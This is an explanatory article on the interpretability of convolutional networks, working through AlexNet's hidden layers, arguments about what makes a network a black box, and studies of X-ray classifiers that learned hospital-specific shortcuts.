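# Why deep convolutional networks are called black boxes, and what is still unknown about their hidden layers

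## What a convolutional network computes between image and label

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes in an image and returns a label for it, such as "ambulance" or "tabby cat". It has a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the previous layer. The layers between the image and the label are the hidden layers. People know what the image shows and what the label means, but nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers in the hidden layers. This is the main reason researchers call such networks black boxes. Researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether those numbers have meanings that people can recover, and whether to look for them in single numbers or in combinations.

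Convolutional networks go back to the 1980s, and by the end of the 1990s banks were using one to read handwritten digits on cheques. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from Dive into Deep Learning, recounts that in most computer vision of that time, engineers designed fixed procedures to turn pixels into a list of measurements, and only the classifier at the end learned from examples. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, the network that changed this in 2012. In that year's ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the program's first five guesses. The best system with hand-designed measurements was wrong on 26.2% of the images. An ensemble of seven AlexNets was wrong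 on 15.3%, and a single one on about 18%.

AlexNet is small by present standards. It has eight layers, few enough to follow one at a time, and much of the later research on hidden layers used it.

### One image through AlexNet

The input is a photograph of 227 by 227 pixels. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so the network starts from 154,587 numbers. The first layer contains 96 filters, each a block of 363 numbers called weights, arranged 11 by 11 by 3. The network lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. This sliding weighted sum is called a convolution. The filter fits (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 times in each direction, so each filter turns the image into a 55 by 55 grid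 of numbers.

CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, the notes for a Stanford course on computer vision, illustrates the operation with a filter of three weights: 1, 0 and −1. If this filter slides along a row of pixels with brightness 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, the weighted sums are 0, 7 and 7. The sum is zero where the brightness is constant and positive where it drops from left to right, so the filter is a crude detector of one kind of edge. On the mirror-image row, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, the sums are −7, −7 and 0.

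The filter keeps the same weights wherever it goes. An edge that is worth detecting in one part of a photograph is probably worth detecting in another, and the saving is large: by the count in CS231n, the first layer needs 34,944 weights and biases with sharing and about 105.7 million without it. One filter applied at every position in this way is a *unit*, and the number that a unit produces at one position for one image is an *activation*. (Usage varies. Many papers call a unit a channel, a feature map or a neuron, while the Stanford notes count every cell of the grid as a neuron of its own, which gives the first layer 290,400 neurons where a count of units gives 96.)

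After the convolution, the network applies a rectifier, usually called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the small example, it would keep the two 7s and turn the two −7s into zeros, so the unit would respond to a drop in brightness but not to a rise. The network depends on the rectifier because a stack of convolutions with nothing in between would amount to a single weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers it had.

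Pooling then shrinks the grid. AlexNet slides a 3 by 3 window over one unit's activations, two positions at a time, and keeps only the largest value in each window, which reduces the grid from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27. This loses some information about exact position, because the output is the same wherever in the window the largest value lies.

The second layer applies filters to these grids, as the first did to the image. Each filter covers the outputs of many first-layer units at once, so its weights multiply activations instead of colour values. The other convolutional layers work the same way, with pooling only after the first, second and fifth. The sizes below leave out a rescaling step that later versions dropped.

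| Stage | Grid | Units | Numbers for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 227 × 227 | 3 colours | 154,587 |
| Layer 1, convolution | 55 × 55 | 96 | 290,400 |
| after pooling | 27 × 27 | 96 | 69,984 |
| Layer 2, convolution | 27 × 27 | 256 | 186,624 |
| after pooling | 13 × 13 | 256 | 43,264 |
| Layer 3, convolution | 13 × 13 | 384 | 64,896 |
| Layer 4, convolution | 13 × 13 | 384 | 64,896 |
| Layer 5, convolution | 13 × 13 | 256 | 43,264 |
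| after pooling | 6 × 6 | 256 | 9,216 |
| Layers 6 and 7, fully connected | none | 4,096 each | 4,096 each |
| Layer 8, output | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the last three layers, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the stage before it, so there is no filter to slide across the input. The final thousand sums are scores, one per category, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

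Other descriptions of AlexNet give slightly different grids. The original paper gives the image size as 224 by 224, but the CS231n notes point out that this cannot be right as stated, because (224 − 11)/4 is not a whole number. Their guess is that Krizhevsky padded the image with three extra pixels and did not mention it. The version in Dive into Deep Learning uses 224, rounds down, and gets a fifth layer of 12 by 12.

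The grid gets coarser from the top of the table to the bottom, while the number of units mostly grows. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, describes this as a gradual transformation of the image from a spatial to a semantic representation. The sizes in the table support the loss of spatial detail, but they cannot show that the later numbers are semantic, because that depends on what the numbers represent.

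### Activation vectors, directions and bases

The running example is the fifth layer, often called conv5 in papers. It has 256 units on a 13 by 13 grid, so it produces 256 × 169 = 43,264 activations for each photograph. In a version of the network that runs on a single processor, each of its filters has 3 × 3 × 384 = 3,456 weights. An activation in conv5 depends on far more of the photograph than a first-layer activation does. Given the filter sizes and step lengths of the earlier layers, each position in conv5 draws on a square of 163 by 163 pixels, and the squares for neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. At the edges of the grid, part of the square falls outside the photograph.

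The 43,264 numbers can be grouped by unit or by position. Each unit has a 13 by 13 map of where in the image it responded. At any one position there are 256 numbers, one from each unit, all computed from the same part of the image. This list of 256 numbers is the *activation vector* at that position. One can picture it as a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit.

Three units are enough to show what can be done with such a vector. Suppose that at some position their activations are (4, 0, 3). Someone who wants to describe the vector by a single number could take the activation of the first unit, which is 4. Or they could take a weighted sum of all three. A fixed set of weights for this purpose is a *direction*, normally scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to one, and computing the weighted sum is called projecting the vector on the direction. With the direction (0.8, 0,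 0.6), the projection is

0.8 × 4 + 0 × 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.

Reading the first unit's value is also a projection, onto the direction (1, 0, 0). A direction with all its weight on one unit is called *axis-aligned*.

The projection of 5 is also the length of the activation vector, because (4, 0, 3) points exactly along (0.8, 0, 0.6). No other direction of length 1 would give a larger projection. If the third unit had been inactive, making the activations (4, 0, 0), the projection would have dropped to 3.2, although the first unit would have been as active as before. The projection therefore measures how far the two units are active together in a ratio of four to three, which neither unit measures alone.

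A *basis* is a set of directions that is enough to describe every vector in the space. The three axes form one basis. Rotating them gives another, such as (0.8, 0, 0.6), (0, 1, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8), which are still perpendicular to one another. The projections of (4, 0, 3) on these three directions are 5, 0 and 0, and multiplying the first direction by five gives back (4, 0, 3). The same vector therefore has two nonzero coordinates in the original basis but only one in the rotated basis. If the first rotated direction corresponded to "wheel", a person reading the units one by one would find two partial traces of a wheel, where the rotated basis would give a single clear one.

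The same choice exists in conv5, with 256 dimensions instead of three. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) use "natural basis" for the basis whose directions are the individual units, and show why the network's performance cannot determine which basis to use. Let f(x) be the activation vector for an image x, let g be the rest of the network, and let Q be any rotation. Replace the activation vector with r = Q f(x), and have the later layers undo the rotation first, so that they compute g(Qᵀr). The output for each image is unchanged, so every rotation of the layer holds the same information and gives the same accuracy.

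The unit axes differ from other directions in one respect: the rectifier acts along them, setting each unit's negative sums to zero regardless of the other units. This makes the axes special in the network's arithmetic, but only experiments can decide whether they are also special in its meaning, if it has any.

### How training sets the filters

AlexNet's weights, about 60 million numbers that compute each layer's representation from the one before, started as small random values. Training adjusted them by running 1.2 million labelled photographs through the network about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards. The adjustments aim to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. *Learning Internal Representations*, an early account of this training method, uses half the sum of the squared differences between the target and actual outputs. Classifiers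 such as AlexNet use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

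The loss compares the network's output with the label and contains no term for what the hidden layers compute. A filter in conv5 therefore ends up with whatever weights helped to reduce the output error, and no one specifies what it should detect. Which unit learns a given feature depends on the random initialization, so there is no reason to expect unit 13 in one training run to resemble unit 13 in the next.

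The weights of a first-layer filter apply directly to colour values, so we can display them as a small picture. In AlexNet, these pictures show recognizable stripes and edges at various angles and blobs of contrasting colours. We can't display conv5 filters this way because their weights apply to the activations of other hidden units.

### Convolutional networks today, and vision transformers

Convolutional networks are still widely used, including in software that analyzes medical scans and in the camera systems of cars. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes architectures based on them as ubiquitous in computer vision. Among AlexNet's successors, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet appear most often in research on hidden layers. They have many more layers than AlexNet (one common ResNet has 152) but use largely the same operations.

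The main alternative to convolutional networks is the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers had developed for translating text, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 196 patches. It uses learned weights to turn each patch's pixel values into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest of the paper's three models. It then adds another learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image. The network also processes an extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch, and computes the label from the token's final state.

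All 197 vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks (12 in the smallest model). Each block has two steps. In the first, self-attention, each vector receives a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors, with weights that depend on the image. In the second, a small two-layer network processes each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector.

A vision transformer differs most from a convolutional network in how information travels across the image. An activation in AlexNet's fifth layer depends only on a square 163 pixels wide, and if an object moves, the activations it causes move roughly with it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have this structure built into every layer, whereas a vision transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from data. In the transformer, any patch can affect any other from the first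 block onwards. A slight preference for neighbouring pixels remains, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) observes, because pixels within a patch always go through the network together, while pixels in different patches interact only through self-attention.

The vision transformer needs more training data than a convolutional network because it has fewer built-in assumptions about images. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models on ImageNet alone, without strong measures against overfitting, the models were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. After training on 303 million images, their largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same images, and its training took about a quarter as much computation.

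A vision transformer also has activation vectors, one per patch and one for the class token, and they can be projected on directions just as in conv5. But the axes have a different status, because no rectifier acts on the vector passed from block to block. GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that treats each number separately, is applied inside each block's two-layer network, which has 3,072 units in the smallest model. The argument that single units deserve attention because the rectifier acts on each one separately therefore applies to a convolutional layer, and perhaps to the inside of a transformer's blocks, but not to the vector passed between blocks, where many studies of vision transformers take their measurements.

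## What "black box" means when every weight can be read

In engineering, a black box is a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. A published convolutional network does not fit this description, because anyone can download AlexNet's weights, run a photograph through the network and print every activation in conv5, so researchers who call it a black box must mean something else. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable. On this view, these systems are intrinsically opaque because they are complex and "sub-symbolic", which roughly means that they compute with numbers that do not stand for words or rules. The view combines two separate complaints, that a network is too large to follow and that its parts have no assigned meaning. People also use the phrase "black box" for systems that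 are secret, and for systems whose training gives no reason for the value of any particular weight.

### Secrecy, size, meaning and training

Some systems are opaque because a company or government keeps their code and weights secret, and publishing them would solve that problem. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets aside these systems, as well as public ones that users lack the training to read. It focuses on systems that remain opaque even to skilled people with full access. AlexNet's code and weights are public, though those of networks in medical and driving products may well be secret.

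Lipton (2016) gives the complaint about size a fairly exact form in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time, given the input and parameters. In AlexNet, computing the 43,264 activations in conv5 alone takes about 150 million multiplications, 3,456 for each activation. At one multiplication per second, without sleep, that would take nearly five years. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human limits leave only a few orders of magnitude open to dispute. AlexNet is clearly outside that range.

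The size of a model can differ greatly from the number of steps needed for one prediction. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, has more than a million end points if every path contains 20 questions, but each prediction needs only 20 answers. AlexNet has about 60 million weights and needs roughly 1.1 billion multiplications per photograph, because its convolutional layers use each weight at many positions. Other kinds of models can also be large or need many steps per prediction, and Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network.

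Creel doubts that stepping through a calculation is enough to understand a program. If a program stops immediately with an error message, we can easily follow what it did on that input but learn little about the program as a whole. She asks for knowledge of how the parts work together. She also distinguishes between knowing how code carries out a procedure and knowing which procedure it is. Given the weights and an image, a patient person could trace every activation in a small network and predict the label without knowing why the network classifies images successfully or how much each unit contributed. Creel quotes the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), who attributes the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between high-dimensional optimization and how people reason and assign meanings.

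One complaint about deep networks is that their individual parts have no clear meaning. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". AlexNet's inputs have such an explanation, but nearly every step after its first layer lacks one. Even a clearly labeled part can mislead. In a linear model that predicts flu, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

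The complaint about training does not apply to a simple naive Bayes spam filter. The filter stores how often each word occurred in spam and in other mail, so anyone can check its number for "prize" by counting.

A weight in AlexNet is its random starting value plus all the corrections made in training. Each correction depended on the images the network had just processed and on the values of all the other weights at that moment. With a complete log of the training run, we could trace how the weight reached its final value, but we still wouldn't know what it is for. A network with only two weights would have the same problem if it learned from images in random order, so the problem isn't just one of size. Lipton calls the missing property algorithmic transparency. For a linear model, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but we have no such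 guarantee for deep networks. Creel adds that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned. People wrote AlexNet's learning algorithm, so they know exactly what it is.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three properties, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them. Anyone can read the weights of a published AlexNet, but the network lacks all three properties because it is too large for a person to follow, its hidden units have no assigned meanings, and its training does not explain its weights.

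Whether a network must remain a black box depends on whether opacity is a property of the network alone or also depends on what people know about it. In a 2009 definition that Creel quotes, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements. If Humphreys is right, a network could stop being a black box without any change to its weights, because someone had worked out what its units do. The received view leaves less room for this because it treats opacity as a property of the network itself.

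### The argument from the gap

The complaint about meaning rests on an argument that we can set out in steps:

1. People fix the meanings of the input and the output.
2. Training constrains only the relation between input and output.
3. Many different internal arrangements produce the same relation.
4. Therefore, nobody can read the meaning of the hidden layers off the inputs and outputs.

The claim about the two ends is true of what people mean by the inputs and outputs. Whoever labelled the photographs used "tabby cat" in its ordinary sense, but the network may respond to something that merely accompanies cats in them. The claim about training is true because the loss has no term for the hidden layers. If anything, training constrains the network less than the argument assumes, because it tests the relation between image and label only on the training images. Lipton notes that convolutional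 networks have misclassified photographs after changes too small for a person to see, although the same networks did well on ordinary test images.

The claim about internal arrangements needs a proof, and a very small network is enough to show how it goes. Suppose that a network looks at two neighbouring pixels with brightness x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right. It has two hidden units and one output, a score:

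A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = 2A + B

Unit A responds when brightness drops from left to right, and unit B responds when it rises. The score is twice A's activation plus B's. For the pixels (9, 2), A's activation is 7 and B's is 0, so the score is 14. For (2, 9), A's activation is 0 and B's is 7, so the score is 7.

Now store B first and A second, and let each unit keep its outgoing weight, the number that multiplies its activation in the next layer. The score becomes B + 2A, which is the same sum. The same holds for a layer of any size. If unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, bias bᵢ and outgoing weight vᵢ, a unit in the next layer receives

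v₁ · max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·x + b₂) + …

plus its own bias, and the order of the terms does not affect the total. A layer with n units therefore has n! equivalent orderings, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. For the 256 units of conv5, this number has 507 digits. To move a conv5 unit, one has to move its 3,456 incoming weights, its bias, and the 147,456 weights with which layer 6 reads its pooled 6 by 6 grid.

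The rectifier allows a further change. For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weight by c, the unit contributes

(v/c) · max(0, c(w·x + b)) = (v/c) · c · max(0, w·x + b) = v · max(0, w·x + b),

which is what it contributed before. With c = 10, unit A has incoming weights of 10 and −10 and an outgoing weight of 0.2. For the pixels (9, 2) its activation is now 70 instead of 7, and it still adds 14 to the score. The number c must be positive, because a negative one would let through the sums that the rectifier had blocked. Pooling does no harm, since the largest of several activations is still the largest after multiplication by c.

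The hidden units in a vision transformer block's two-layer network can also be reordered without changing the output, but the rescaling doesn't work there. It requires an activation function like ReLU, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. GELU doesn't have this property.

Training can favour some of these arrangements over others. Many training methods add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If a unit's squared incoming weights add up to P and its squared outgoing weights to R, multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c changes the unit's share of the penalty to c²P + R/c². This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so weight decay favours one value of c, and with it a certain size for the unit's activations. The penalty is the same for every ordering of the units, and the value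 of c does not affect what the unit detects.

These two symmetries prove that many arrangements give the same relation, but they support the conclusion less than they seem to. Unit B responds to a rise in brightness wherever we store it and however we scale it. All that follows is that a unit's number in the layer means nothing, and that an activation of 70 in one unit is not necessarily more important than an activation of 7 in another. For the argument to work, there must be networks that give the same answers with parts that respond to different things. Rotating a layer is one general way to build them. The two-pixel score also has another version, with three units:

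A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

C = max(0, x₁)

D = max(0, x₂)

score = 3A − C + D

Brightness is never negative, so C and D copy the two pixels. The score for (9, 2) is 21 − 9 + 2 = 14, and for (2, 9) it is 0 − 2 + 9 = 7, as before. The two networks give the same score for every pair of pixels, so someone who saw only pixels and scores could not tell which network had produced them. But the new network has no unit that responds to a rise in brightness. The weighted sum A − C + D equals the old unit B, so the new network represents the rise along a direction instead of in a single unit.

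The argument is therefore sound, but its conclusion is narrow. It rules out inferring the hidden layers from the inputs and outputs alone, but a researcher can also read the weights, which are enough to tell the two small networks apart. The argument does not show that hidden layers have no meaning, or that nobody can find that meaning by studying them directly.

That study is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) borrows the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Compiling turns a programmer's text into machine instructions and usually discards the variable names, but a skilled person can often work out what the variables were for. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer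 gave every variable in the original text a purpose. Nobody wrote such a text for a trained network, so there may be no original to recover. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say the approach assumes that single units are intelligible, and they judge that most current research covers only fragments of the task and does not fully explain any network.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, thinks the label "black box" is wrong for convolutional networks. He takes it to mean that deep learning models learn representations that are difficult to extract and present in readable form. In *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, from Deep Learning with Python, he writes that this is "definitely not true for ConvNets". He argues that their representations are easy to turn into pictures because they are largely of visual concepts.

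The chapter maps the activations of one first-layer unit in a small convolutional network that tells dogs from cats, and the unit appears to detect diagonal edges. For Xception, a larger convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Chollet starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it in 30 steps until it strongly activates a chosen unit. One resulting image consists of horizontal lines, which he describes as somewhat like water or fur. He also gives Xception a photograph of two elephants, which it labels "African elephant" with a probability of 90%. A heat map of the regions that favour this label highlights the calf's ears, and he concludes that the network probably uses the ears to tell African elephants from Indian ones.

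This is good evidence that something inside a convolutional network can take a form people recognize. It also weakens the complaint about meaning, because a unit may respond to a pattern that has a name even if nobody assigned the unit a meaning. But the pictures leave a lot open. Chollet's wording allows for either water or fur, and the image does not settle which. It also does not show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, or whether the later layers use it. The heat map is consistent with the network relying on the ears, but testing this would require altering the ears and checking whether the score for "African elephant" falls relative to the score for "Indian elephant".

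Lipton puts such pictures in a separate category, post-hoc interpretation, which can convey useful information about a model without showing how it works. He warns that one common type, the saliency map, may look very different after a single pixel changes. The article *Seeing without knowing* notes that people sometimes treat being able to see a computational system of any kind as knowing how it works.

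The other complaints still apply. Chollet tells his readers that their first-layer units may differ from his. Someone could look at one picture for each of the 256 units in conv5 in an afternoon, but the next layer combines those units using nearly 38 million weights, for which there are no pictures.

### Four test cases

The complaints are easier to tell apart if we apply them to things other than trained networks. In this table, "unexplained origin" extends the complaint about training to parts that did not come from machine learning.

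| Case | Secret | Too large to follow | Parts without assigned meaning | Unexplained origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | One entry no, the whole often yes | No | No |
| Open-source program of a million lines | No | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Two-unit network with hand-set weights | No | No | No | No |
| Human expert | Thoughts are private | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published AlexNet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

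A lookup table lists every possible input with its output. If each pixel has 256 levels of brightness, a table for the two-pixel score has 65,536 rows, and the row for (9, 2) contains the number 14. The table gives the same answers as the two small networks, and it has no hidden parts, so everything in it has a meaning. But no row contains the rule that drops in brightness count double, so removing the hidden layer from a system doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. For photographs of AlexNet's size, the number of rows would have more than 372,000 digits, although looking up one photograph would still be a single step.

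A large open-source program has the opposite strengths. Programmers named its parts and wrote most of them for a reason, but a person who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need almost a year to finish a million lines, and would still not know how they interact. Creel gives an example from cosmology, where researchers on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had not noticed, even though the code was available to read. She also describes climate models that have grown piece by piece and contain "kludges", local fixes that make a program run but have no theoretical motivation, so even code written by people can have parts that come close to having no meaning.

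The two-unit network, with A and B, has a hidden layer but is not a black box in any sense, so hidden layers alone don't make a network a black box. If a training algorithm had started from random weights and arrived at the same ones, nobody would have assigned a meaning to unit B. B would still respond to a rise in brightness, though, and anyone could work this out from its two weights. When a unit's weights come from training, its role is unknown at first, but it becomes hard to find out only in a network of AlexNet's size.

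Lipton remarks that people have none of his three forms of transparency. Nobody can trace a radiologist's reasoning neuron by neuron, say what each connection in her brain stands for, or prove that her education would lead to sound judgement on new cases. She can explain her decisions in words, but the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. Lipton cites college admissions, where reports have found that praise for an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Opacity alone therefore cannot be the reason for accepting a doctor but not a network. The network is easier to study, because researchers can record every activation in conv5 for any photograph, change one of them and run the rest of the network again.

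## Does trust in medical systems require knowing the hidden layers?

Hospitals already use convolutional networks to help read mammograms and other scans. Many researchers think hospitals should not rely on these networks without an explanation of how they reach their answers. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that in medicine and self-driving cars a single wrong decision could kill people, so people must be able to explain a network's decisions in order to depend on it. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, imagine a doctor who learns from a network that a CT scan shows malignant cancer. Even if the network has done well on benchmarks, they expect the doctor to distrust it unless she is convinced that its answer is reasonable for this patient.

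The argument that someone must explain a network before doctors use it has four premises. Medical errors kill patients. A network's accuracy on test images does not show that it is right for the right reasons. Knowing what its hidden layers represent would show this, and no easier method would.

Patients can die because a medical system makes errors, but also because an accurate system is kept out of hospitals. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German screening programme detected only about 70% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two readers examined each mammogram. High stakes are a reason to demand strong evidence that a network works, but they don't determine whether that evidence has to come from the hidden layers.

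### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The premise about test accuracy has the best support, much of it from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with about 7 million weights, to detect pneumonia. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested each on X-rays from other patients.

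They measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
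| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The networks performed significantly worse at other hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the Indiana tests of networks trained at a single hospital. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

The 0.931 is odd because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the mixture, about 73% of the time the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly. About 25% of the time both come from the same hospital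 and the rule ties, and in the remaining 2% it is wrong. Counting each tie as half, the rule's AUC is about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their data, they got 0.861.

A network can only use this shortcut if it can distinguish between the hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

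To test whether the pneumonia networks used such clues, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. The networks relied more on which hospital a patient came from as the gap between the rates widened. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

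This experiment is the strongest evidence in the study, and it did not require looking inside the network. The researchers did use hidden layers elsewhere, computing heat maps from the activations of the last convolutional layer and statistically summarizing a late layer, whose activations varied more with the hospital than with pneumonia. The heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they show which clues were available, not which ones the pneumonia networks used. The researchers did not report what any single unit or direction represents.

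Such shortcuts were almost unavoidable for many early networks for detecting COVID-19 during the pandemic. They learned from positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up with DenseNet-121. Their 408 positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and their negative X-rays came from the NIH collection of 112,120. The networks did well on new images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set had the same problem. The researchers also trained a simpler network, AlexNet, from random weights to see whether it would avoid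 the shortcuts, but it had the same problem too.

DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to look for the shortcuts. The maps highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the shoulders. They also trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often also added or removed markers.

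Finally, they edited the images by hand, in one case swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The editing is better evidence than the heat maps because it directly tests whether the output depends on the marker. It also requires no access to the hidden layers, and none of the methods revealed what any hidden unit represents.

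Hospitals could require networks to be accurate at other hospitals, since testing on patients from elsewhere caught the problem in both studies. But DeGrave and colleagues argue that some shortcuts work at other hospitals too. Their networks could learn to recognize a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and this ability carried over to new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a network can gain accuracy from the patient's sex without detecting any sign of illness.

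Zech and colleagues mention a worse case. In the NIH collection, many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that relies on the tube could do well at any hospital that treats its patients, but it would miss emergency room patients who have a collapsed lung and no tube yet. A test on untreated patients would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to run it. The premise about accuracy therefore holds, and it gives researchers a good reason to look inside the network, because they might find a shortcut that nobody suspected.

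### What doctors do with explanations

If we knew that a network's pneumonia score depended on a direction in a hidden layer that represents cloudy lung tissue, and not on the direction that represents the metal token, that would answer the worry about right reasons, at least for the token. Qi and colleagues tried to produce explanations of roughly this kind. They attached a small extra network to a late hidden layer of a convolutional network and trained it to reproduce the output from a few features. For a photograph of a European goldfinch, two features contributed most to the output, and people who looked at their heat maps could name them "golden feather" and "red forehead".

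Those experiments used images of birds and scenes, however, and doctors usually get a heat map of a single image. A heat map shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If it highlights part of a lung, the network may have responded to the cloudiness of the tissue or to the sharpness of the image in that area.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps at least highlight the right place. The study used seven heat-map methods on three convolutional architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality in the X-rays, and three others did the same independently to show how closely experts agree. The best combination was the Grad-CAM method on DenseNet-121. Its overlap with the first two radiologists' outlines was on average 26.6%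 worse than that of the other three radiologists' outlines, and the gap was 29.4% when only the single most important point was compared.

The results varied widely around these averages. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists', while for consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid) it was 56.1% better. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

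Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that when a heat map disagrees with a radiologist, they cannot tell whether the map or the network is at fault. This is a serious limit because if a network relies on a metal token, an accurate heat map should highlight the token and disagree with the radiologist. A map that matched the radiologist's outline would be wrong about the network. Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines shows whether the maps are useful for finding disease, but a different kind of test is needed to check whether they accurately describe the network.

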